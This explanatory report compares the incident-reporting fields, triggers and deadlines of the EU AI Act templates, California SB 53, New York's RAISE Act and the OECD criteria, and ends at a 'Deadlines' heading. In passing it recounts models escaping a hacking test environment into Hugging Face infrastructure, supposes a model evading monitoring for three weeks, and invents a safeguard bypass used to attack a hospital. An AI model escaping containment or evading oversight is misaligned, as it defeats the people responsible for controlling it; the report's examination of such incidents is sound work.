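# AI incident reporting forms compared field by field: the European Union, California, New York and the OECD

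## What AI incident forms ask for and why they are hard to compare

An AI incident report is a notice to a public authority that an AI system or model has caused harm or behaved in a way the law treats as a serious danger. The company that built the system or model usually has to send it. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each passed laws requiring such reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that develops common policy standards, published a voluntary list of what a report should contain. The drafters had different products, companies and dangers in mind, so a developer may have to describe a single accident caused by its model several times, to different offices and in different terms.

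### What the reports are for

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published a draft form with its notice *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The notice lists four aims: detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, acting quickly and building public trust. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* that accountability falls mainly on the provider, but to a degree on users as well.

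California's legislators wanted reports for something closer to emergency response. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces their finding that prompt reports allow the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when threatening capabilities emerge. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats that finding almost word for word but keeps only the monitoring. The choice of recipient fits the wording, since California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and New York's go to an office inside the state's financial regulator.

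According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, operators and policymakers can learn from incidents in other countries only if reporting is consistent and interoperable.

These aims call for different form designs. A form for early warning has to be short enough to complete before anyone knows the cause. A form for accountability has to ask for the legal entity's name, the product version, and a record of what the company did and when. A form for learning has to ask hundreds of reporters the same questions, with the same set of possible answers, even where the questions suit a particular case badly. A four-item form that a developer can complete in an hour provides very little data for statistical analysis.

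### The law and the form

The law behind a form determines which events a company must report (the trigger), how quickly (the clock), who has to report and who receives the report. The form lists the fields, which are the individual pieces of information to provide, such as the date of the incident.

In the EU, the reporting duty and the form's fields are set out in separate documents. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires certain providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). "Relevant information" is very broad, but on 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template that specifies what to report. Its fields follow a code of practice for general-purpose AI (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published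 reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

California and New York set the minimum contents of a report in statute and left it to an office to build the reporting channel. New York's office can also add requirements by regulation, including for information about what happened after an incident. The OECD's list of fields has no legal force, sets no trigger or deadline for reporting, and requires no one to report. Some of the differences in length therefore arise only because the EU's form is a detailed template, the two states' requirements are statutory minimums, and the OECD's is a list of optional fields.

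Research on incident reporting has paid more attention to the legal side than to what reports contain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, has a framework of seven dimensions: policy goal, who submits and receives reports, type of incident, how far the risk has materialized, enforcement, anonymity of reporters, and what happens after a report. The framework does not cover the contents of the report. This omission is defensible for designing a system from scratch, since an agency can revise a form far more easily than a legislature can revise a legal duty, but it means the framework gives little help to a compliance officer who has to fill in three different forms.

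### The systems, models and companies covered

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the product built around one or more models, with an interface and a purpose. The AI Act treats the two separately from Article 2 onward, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

A high-risk AI system is one whose use can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates borrowers, and the AI components of surgical robots. A client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss describes two ways a system can fall into the category. The first covers regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, and their safety components (Annex I of the Act). The second covers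 a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III). Neither depends on computing power, so a small scoring model can be high-risk. A very large chatbot can stay outside the category, provided its supplier excludes high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its materials. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a blanket prohibition in the terms of service is not enough.

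A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. It poses systemic risk when its capabilities are so advanced, or its reach so wide, that failures could spread across the EU. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have such advanced capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

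California and New York both regulate frontier models and define them the same way. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Any frontier model therefore also exceeds the EU compute threshold, but a model between the two thresholds can fall under the EU duty without falling under the state ones.

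A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. In both California and New York, the statutes require every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, and in New York only they face the civil penalty for failing to report. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) leaves out smaller developers when it describes New York's law, the RAISE Act, as covering companies above $500 million. The New York law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

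Any of these thresholds could change. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the three frontier definitions.

### One product, two forms

Suppose a recruitment company fine-tunes a large general-purpose model to rank job applicants, and the ranking turns out to push women down the list. Paul, Weiss point out that a business which adapts a general-purpose model to a listed high-risk use may become the provider of a high-risk system. If so, the recruitment company would report to a national authority on the high-risk template. The developer of the underlying model has a separate duty to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The law firm A&O Shearman observes that the draft guidance on high-risk incidents does not cover that duty. If the bias came from the model,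 both companies might have something to report, but neither would hold all the facts, because the recruiter knows which applicants lost out and the developer knows how it trained the model. California and New York would probably receive nothing, because their definition of a critical safety incident centers on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

An incident can also involve a model but no high-risk system. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. The models were being tested and had no recruitment or medical purpose, so the high-risk template did not apply.

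### Crosswalks and the five relations

A crosswalk is a table that matches the fields of one form to the fields of another. Many crosswalks record only that two items are related, without saying how. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this weakness with a table that links one standard's "Identity Governance" to another's "Account Management". The table doesn't show whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap, so its users have to read both documents to find out.

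Naming the relation between two fields makes them easier to compare. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* lists five relations from set theory, which also apply to form fields and are given plainer names here. The examples below show whether an answer in field A can be used to fill in field B. The California and New York date fields are real, and the other pairs are invented.

| Relation of A to B | NIST's term | Example | Filling in B from A |
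|---|---|---|---|
| Same | equal to | A: date of the critical safety incident (California). B: date of the critical safety incident (New York) | Copy it |
| Broader | superset of | A: first and last day of the incident. B: first day | Take the part that fits |
| Narrower | subset of | A: number of deaths. B: number of deaths and serious injuries | Copy it, then find the injuries |
| Overlapping | intersects with | A: injuries and property damage. B: injuries and violations of fundamental rights | Copy the injuries, leave out the property damage, look elsewhere for the rights |
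| No counterpart | not related to | A: date on which the company learned of the incident. B: no field on the other form covers this | Nothing to copy |

A crosswalk that works well from a long form to a short one may be nearly useless in reverse, because broader fields then have to be matched to narrower ones.

Calling two fields the same is also a judgment about meaning, because fields with identical wording can mean different things. If a model evades its developer's monitoring for three weeks before an engineer notices, the date of the incident could be the first day, the last day or the day of discovery. California's and New York's date fields count as the same here because both the wording and the definition of the incident match, but the two offices could still issue instructions that give the fields different meanings. Scarfone and colleagues accept that mapping ideas in ordinary prose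 takes human interpretation, and they recommend documenting the purpose of a mapping before starting on it. The purpose matters because two fields might be similar enough for a researcher counting incidents but not for a company that must sign the report.

### Tick-boxes and free text

How well two fields match also depends on the kind of answer they take. One of California's required items, whether an incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, takes a yes or no. California's "short and plain statement" of the incident is free text. Almost any fact can easily be copied into a free-text field. Converting free text into tick-box answers is harder, because someone has to read the statement and decide which box it supports. If the statement doesn't mention injuries, there may have been none, or nobody may have checked.

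Closed lists also cause problems when their categories differ. If one form offers "physical injury" and another offers "serious harm to health", a psychiatric breakdown fits only the second.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's office must do the same from January 2028. Where incident reports are mostly prose, officials will have to choose their own categories for these summaries, and nothing requires the two states to choose the same ones. The OECD's list of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, is meant to prevent such differences. But the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* also lets countries tailor their response to domestic policy, so two countries could adopt the list and still differ.

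### Who reports to whom, and from when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules on which high-risk reporting depends, so older guides that give August 2026 as the start of that reporting are out of date. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 under *Article 113, EU AI Act*, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that the Omnibus did not defer them. In New York, reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

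| Instrument | Who reports | To whom | Binding or voluntary | Date of application | Version described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk template (EU AI Act, Article 73) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities | Binding duty; the form is a draft | Article 73: 2 August 2026. High-risk rules: 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) | Draft 1.0.0, 26 September 2025 |
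| Code report (EU AI Act, Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Binding duty; the code of practice is voluntary | 2 August 2025 | Commission template, 4 November 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; members of the public may report | Office of Emergency Services | Binding on developers | January 2026 | Act of 29 September 2025 |
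| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers; members of the public may report | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Binding on developers | 1 January 2027 | Amending bill S. 8828, print of 8 January 2026; amendment signed 27 March 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | State authorities | Binding on developers | 2027 | Act of 2026 |
| OECD criteria | Whoever an adopting country chooses | Whichever body that country chooses | Voluntary | None | OECD paper, 2025 |

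## The EU form for serious incidents with high-risk AI systems

The high-risk template still appears to be a draft. The AI Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Commission published draft guidance and a draft form on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, asking in particular for examples of overlap with other reporting regimes. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Digital Omnibus came out on 24 July 2026, the Commission had still not published the final guidance. The draft guidance is visibly unfinished, with several lists ending in a bracketed ellipsis and a sentence on when providers should contact product-certification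 bodies stopping at a colon.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. The table lists each harm and how the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets it. The deadlines come from the statutory text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*.

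| Harm in Article 3(49) | Reading in the draft guidance | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Death of a person | No special reading | 10 days after awareness |
| (a) Serious harm to a person's health | Includes hospitalization, impairment of a body function and serious psychological disease | 15 days |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes damage that requires physical rebuilding and the loss of records that nobody can restore | 2 days |
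| (c) Infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference on a large scale | 15 days, or 2 for a "widespread infringement" |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property: loss of its intended use, with damage above 5% of the purchase price. Environment: depends on extent, duration and reversibility | 15 days |

The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission treats a malfunction as any failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation, including misclassifications and temporary downtime. Almost any fault would qualify, so whether an event counts as a serious incident depends mainly on whether serious harm followed.

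A fault counts as a cause if, without it, the harm would not have happened or would more probably than not have been avoided. Harm still counts when it results from a human decision based on the system's output. In one of the Commission's examples, software misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the result and the patient is harmed. In another, an employer considers only the CVs that a biased filter has let through. The draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use by the system's users, but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A physician's decision to trust a doubtful result too readily could fall into either category.

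A disruption to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to meet point (b). The Commission's examples include contaminated water and a power substation that would take years to replace. On this reading, a week-long national blackout would probably not qualify if engineers restored the grid without rebuilding anything, although any resulting deaths would fall under point (a). A provider that cannot tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible should still submit an initial report.

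Point (c), on fundamental rights, doesn't include the word "serious", which appears in the other three points. But the European Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. That is a good administrative reason, but the Act contains no such threshold of scale, and a court could read point (c) more broadly. The draft is also inconsistent, because its examples of indirect harm include a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, after which a lender refuses the loan. A single refused loan is hardly large-scale, and it doesn't fit any of the other three points either.

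The 5% figure for property is a minimum, and damage above it is not automatically serious. Suppose a faulty AI safety component damages a lift that cost €200,000. The minimum is €10,000, so €8,000 of damage would not be serious. Damage of €15,000 would exceed the minimum, but would probably still not be serious if the lift remained fit for use. The Commission also lists other considerations, including the property's cultural significance and the effect of its loss on people's livelihoods.

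### Deadlines and incomplete reports

The deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

The maximum reporting periods run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as a bank that has bought a credit-scoring tool. If the period starts when the bank becomes aware, several days can pass before the tool's provider hears of the incident. The European Commission proposes to limit this delay by having deployers tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

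A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete initial report and follow it with a complete one, for which Article 73 sets no deadline. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification.

Providers must also investigate without delay, but they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. When a provider can patch software within hours, the quickest fix may also destroy the evidence. The provider doesn't need the authorities' permission, so it could send them a short message and then make the repair.

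### Sectors with a narrower duty

Some providers already report incidents under other EU laws, so Article 73 requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights (point (c)) under the AI Act.

Medical devices are partly exempt from Article 73. If diagnostic software that the law treats as a medical device contributes to a patient's death, the provider does not have to report the death under Article 73, and the medical-device rules apply instead. The provider must still report infringements of patients' fundamental rights under the AI Act, to an authority that the member state has chosen for the purpose. Two of the four examples of indirect harm in the draft guidance involve missed or mistaken diagnoses, and the exemption would probably cover much of the software used for such diagnoses.

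In finance, the European Commission cites the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which already requires financial entities to report major IT incidents on standard templates. A bank that provides its own credit-scoring system would therefore use the AI Act form only for rights infringements. The Commission's examples include a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from predominantly minority neighborhoods, and a tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises insurance premiums accordingly.

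For critical infrastructure, the draft narrows the reporting duty for more providers than the Act does. Article 73(9) narrows it for *providers* that are subject to equivalent reporting laws. The Commission applies the narrower duty to all the infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, on the ground that those sectors have such laws. But a software company that sells a load-balancing system to a grid operator may have no equivalent duty of its own. The Act would then require the company to report all serious incidents, while the draft would require it to report only rights infringements. Elsewhere, the draft tells providers to treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident when an infrastructure operator has reported it and their AI caused it, which is hard to reconcile with the sector-wide exception. If that exception prevails, the two-day deadline for infrastructure will cover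 hardly any of the systems built to run infrastructure.

Providers of AI in lifts and toys have the full reporting duty and may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the product's own rules. Article 73 does not cover AI built into motor vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery into the same group as vehicles and aircraft, so the draft is out of date in grouping it with lifts and toys. The Commission must add requirements that reflect Article 73 to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

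### The five parts of the template

The table lists the fields in version 1.0.0 of the European Commission's form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*.

| Part | Fields | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Administrative information | Receiving authority; its reference number for the incident | Short text |
| | Date of submission; start and end of the incident; date and time of detection; "manufacturer awareness date of reportability"; expected date of the next report | Dates |
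| | Type of report (five options); classification of the incident (eight options) | Tick-boxes |
| | Submitter's role; contact details of the provider, its authorized representative and any other submitter | Tick-boxes and short text |
| | Bodies that have already received a report; the law it was made under | Short text |
| 2. AI system information | Registration number in the EU database; system name; description and intended purpose; model; catalogue, serial and batch numbers; software and firmware versions | Mostly short text |
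| 3. Incident information | What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause; remedial actions | Free text |
| | Estimated number of users affected; operator at the time; contact details of the person who first reported the incident | Number, tick-box and short text |
| 4. Provider analysis | Preliminary findings; initial corrective or preventive actions; planned investigations | Free text |
| | In a final report: root causes, or the reason the incident was not reportable | Free text |
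| | Whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment, and whether the assessment is still adequate | Yes or no, with explanation |
| 5. General comments | Anything else | Free text |

The form has 76 lettered fields, 47 of which are for names, addresses and other contact details. An EU provider that files its own report can leave two of the four contact blocks empty.

#### Dates and types of report

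The form has separate fields for the dates when the incident began, when the provider detected it, when the provider concluded that the law required a report, and when it submitted the report. An authority can therefore see how long a fault went unnoticed, which a single "date of incident" would not show. For example, if a hiring tool starts rejecting qualified women on 1 March and the provider detects the pattern on 20 March, the authority can see that the fault went unnoticed for 19 days.

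However, none of these dates reliably marks the start of the reporting period. Under Article 73, the period runs from awareness of the serious incident, and the lawyers' conclusion may come later. An authority that counted from 28 March could give the provider eight days too many. The form also has no field for the date the deployer became aware, even though the period can start on that date.

A report can be initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, final for a reportable incident, or final for a non-reportable one. The last option makes it safer to report early, since a provider that finds its system was not responsible can close the file with a written explanation. The Act sets no deadline for the complete report, so the only commitment on timing in the form is the expected date of the next report, which the provider chooses.

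#### Classification and widespread infringements

The form has eight classification boxes. Seven cover the four points of Article 3(49), and the eighth is for "all other reportable incidents". Article 3(49) is a closed list, so the purpose of the eighth box is unclear. The other labels are looser than the law. The box for health omits "serious", and the boxes for infrastructure omit both "serious" and "irreversible". A provider that worked from the form alone might report incidents that the law does not require it to report.

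The form has no box for a widespread infringement, which is roughly an unlawful practice that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects women in Spain, France and Poland. If that amounts to a widespread infringement, the provider would tick the box for fundamental rights and have two days to report it. A provider whose tool did this only in Spain would tick the same box but have 15 days. The Spanish authority could tell the two cases apart only by reading the free text.

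The form's layout makes cross-border incidents even harder to spot. Providers must report to the authorities of every member state where the incident occurred, but the form has a field for only one receiving authority and none for listing the countries affected. If an incident occurred in three member states, each authority could receive a report without learning from its structured fields that the other two had also received one.

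The European Commission counts a widespread infringement under Article 73 only if it is also a serious incident. A separate yes-or-no field would therefore work better than a ninth box, because the provider could still classify the underlying harm. A list of affected countries would help the authority check the answer.

#### Reports under other laws

One incident can trigger several EU reporting duties. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. A single online platform passes each notification to the relevant national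 response teams and to ENISA.

The provider states in the AI template whom it has already notified and under which law, but the template has no field for the other report's date or reference number. An authority would have to ask for those details before it could match the files.

#### System data

Serial and batch numbers are useful for a lift or a ventilator, where a fault may affect a single production run. A hiring tool that runs on the provider's servers is the same for every customer, so the useful fields are instead the software version and the EU database number, which links the report to the system's public registration.

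No field on the form identifies the general-purpose AI model underlying a product. The field called "Model" sits beside the catalogue number and almost certainly means the product's own model. If three companies in three countries built hiring tools on the same general-purpose model, and an update to it introduced the same bias into all of them, each company would report its own product to its own national authority. A search of the reports would not reveal the common cause unless all three companies named the underlying model in the free text, and in the same way.

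This gap would be easy to close. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission, which includes the AI Office, so the reports will reach the right institution. The amended Article 25(4), as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires a provider and the supplier of an AI model to agree in writing on the information the provider needs to comply with the Act. Most providers should therefore be able to name the model and its version.

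#### The incident and the provider's analysis

A single free-text box covers what went wrong, the effects and the probable cause. The only measure of scale is the estimated number of users affected, but with many high-risk systems the people harmed are not the users. The provider of a hiring tool could truthfully enter "12" for the recruiters at one client when the tool had wrongly rejected 4,000 applicants. The form also has no numerical field for deaths or injuries, so officials who want totals will have to extract them from the text.

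Part 4 covers the investigation that Article 73 requires, from preliminary findings to root causes and a review of the risk assessment. It has a field for "initial" corrective or preventive actions but none for the final ones. It also has no field for notice that the provider is about to alter the system, so the provider has to give that notice in a general comment or a separate message.

Part 5 ends with a disclaimer that the provider, by submitting the report, does not accept that the system failed or that it caused the incident. The signatory affirms only that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. This protects companies that report before they know the cause, and an early-warning system depends on such reports.

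### Signs of a medical-device ancestor

Several details suggest that the drafters adapted a form for medical devices. The template mostly calls the reporting company the "provider", as the AI Act does, but one date field uses "manufacturer". The system description has a stray label, "Nomenclature text", which would suit a form that classifies products by a standard vocabulary. The batch and firmware fields also suggest a form designed for physical products.

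In a footnote to the draft guidance, the European Commission states that its list of serious health harms was "inspired by" guidance on reporting incidents with medical devices. That explains why the list includes harms such as foetal distress and longer surgical procedures, which would be unlikely in a list written for recruitment or credit software.

The evidence that the form itself came from medical-device reporting is weaker. Manufacturers and batch numbers appear throughout EU product law, so these details could have come from another product form. Whatever the source, medical-device providers will be among those who use the template least, because they need it only to report infringements of fundamental rights. For these, the form has a single tick-box and no field for the right infringed or the group affected.

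### When the duty takes effect

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and most duties of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed a flexible start that depended on technical standards being ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

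Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. It has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it probably binds almost nobody yet.

The main reason is that Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, is in the postponed chapter. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. With limited exceptions, it applies the whole regulation to high-risk systems on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system released in 2026 belongs to this group.

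It is difficult to argue that providers of obvious Annex III systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must already report under Article 73, because Annex III depends on Article 6(2) for its legal effect. The argument for this reading is that Parliament and the Council listed the provisions they were postponing and could easily have added Article 73. Reporting now would also be hard to put into practice. The deployers' duty to inform providers is among the postponed rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems. A cautious provider could still send a voluntary report.

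Even after December 2027, many systems will remain exempt. The provider of a hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 does not have to report incidents unless the tool's design changes significantly after the start date. Under the recitals, further units of the same type and model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the exemption for private-sector tools has no end date. The number of exempt systems will depend heavily on whether regulators treat a major software update, or a switch to a new underlying model, as a significant change in design. A low number of reports in 2028 would therefore be poor evidence that high-risk systems are safe.

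The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the provider will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems from law enforcement authorities and financial institutions. Cuatrecasas describes the infrastructure exception as covering biometric systems, but the exception refers to point 2 of Annex III, which is about infrastructure. The AI Office will also receive reports on high-risk systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It must forward the information to the authority in the provider's home country, which may not be where the harm occurred. The template predates this change by ten months, and its recipient line still reads "receiving market surveillance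 authority".

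## The EU report for the most capable general-purpose models

Most reporting on high-risk systems will start in December 2027 or later. But providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

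### A duty without a list of fields

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires providers to track, document and report information about serious incidents. It does not list fields for the report, and its only deadline is "without undue delay".

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists a stated deadline among four elements a reporting duty needs to be enforceable in practice, and finds no deadline in the EU duty. Calling the duty unenforceable for that reason seems too strong, because the Commission could still fine a company that waited six months to report a fatal incident. In less clear cases, though, it would have to argue each time about how much delay was undue.

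Article 55 binds providers of *models*, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. On a strict reading, a developer might have nothing to report until someone had built its model into a product. Recital 115, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's page *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, supports a broader reading because it covers serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties.

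The general-purpose AI code of practice (the Code) deals with most of these gaps in Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, and its deadlines depend on whether the model's involvement led directly or indirectly to harm. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

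### Signatories and everyone else

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

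Many of the 21 will probably never file a report, because the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs drafted it assuming that 5 to 15 companies would provide such models, but warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Free-text reports might work much less well for a hundred companies than for a dozen well-staffed ones.

A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, since Article 55(2) says providers "may rely on" codes for this purpose (reproduced in Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). The Code's own objectives add that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance (available online in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the benefit to signatories as a presumption of conformity, which is stronger than the Act's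 wording.

A company that has not signed the Code of Practice must still track, document and report serious incidents. It must choose the contents and deadlines of its reports and be ready to defend them to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as demonstrating compliance through "other appropriate methods", a phrase that does not specify the minimum contents of a report. The simplest course may be to use the Commission's template anyway, because Digital Policy Alert describes it as a way to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), which applies whether or not a company has signed.

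### The nine items

Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine items of information. Signatories must supply the first seven in the initial report and add the other two later, as they become available.

The Code gives no sample answers, so the table uses an invented case. An attacker bypasses a general-purpose model's safeguards and uses the model to break into a hospital's network. Staff lose access to patient records for three days, and a patient dies after receiving the wrong drug.

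| Item | A good answer in the hospital case | Initial report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, approximate if necessary | 3 to 6 March, with the events that mark each date and a note that the first is an estimate | Yes |
| 2. Resulting harm, and the victim or affected group | One death, 40 postponed operations and 9,000 patients whose records were unavailable, with no names | Yes |
| 3. Chain of events | A dated sequence from the first suspicious prompt to the death, with suspected steps marked as such | Yes |
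| 4. Model involved | The exact version, and whether the attacker used the developer's own app or another company's product | Yes |
| 5. Description of the material that sets out the model's involvement | An inventory of account logs, transcripts and code, and who holds each | Yes |
| 6. Response so far and planned | Account closed on 9 March; new filter due on 20 March | Yes |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other hospitals about the technique; "none" is also a permissible answer | Yes |
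| 8. Root cause analysis | The prompts, the model's outputs, and why the safeguards failed to stop them | Not required |
| 9. Connected patterns from monitoring | 60 similar attempts in the previous month, 58 of which the filters blocked | Not required |

Items 3 and 8 are easy to confuse. Item 3, the chain of events, covers what happened at the hospital and how the model was involved. A developer can often reconstruct this within days from its logs and a call to the victim. Item 8, the root cause analysis, covers why the model produced its outputs. Researchers may need weeks of testing to find that out, and may not fully succeed.

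Naming only the model family would give too little detail for item 4. The Code's glossary defines "model" as the relevant version or versions, and versions can differ in their tools and safeguards. If the attacker used a version with a weaker filter, an official who saw only the family name could draw the wrong conclusion about the other versions.

The high-risk template identifies the product but not the general-purpose model inside it, while the nine items identify the model but not the product. Two companies could therefore report the same accident with no identifier in common, unless one mentioned the other's product or model in the narrative.

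Under item 5, the developer describes its evidence but does not have to hand it over, so the AI Office would have to request the logs separately. Signatories may redact a report where other EU law requires it, which matters when the report contains patients' data.

Signatories to the Code report to the best of their knowledge, and if they don't yet have a piece of information, they must say so in the report. For example, a developer would write "injuries not yet known" instead of leaving injuries out.

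The list of nine items omits some basic facts, including where the incident happened, how many incidents there were, and when the developer learned that its model was involved. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A developer could complete all nine items without answering either of those questions. The Commission's request doesn't prove that the list is inadequate, though, because some of its questions may concern incidents that neither company had formally reported.

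### The Commission's template

The Commission issued its template of 4 November 2025 in PDF and Word to promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The template appears to include all nine of the Code's items and add nothing of substance.

The act legal list of reportable information is almost identical to the Code's, except that it uses "provider" instead of "Signatory" and adds short labels to three items: "available evidence", "response" and "recommendation". "Provider" fits Article 55 better because the legal duty doesn't depend on signing the Code.

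The law firm's main criticism is that the template has no field for the status of a report. A long incident could produce an initial report, several intermediate reports and a final one, all on the same form. Officials could try to infer the status from whether a report includes a root cause analysis, but a developer might include one early or still lack one in its third update. The draft high-risk template has a tick-box field for status, with five options. Until the Commission adds one to this template, it would help if developers put the status and a sequence number at the top of each report.

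### Deadlines

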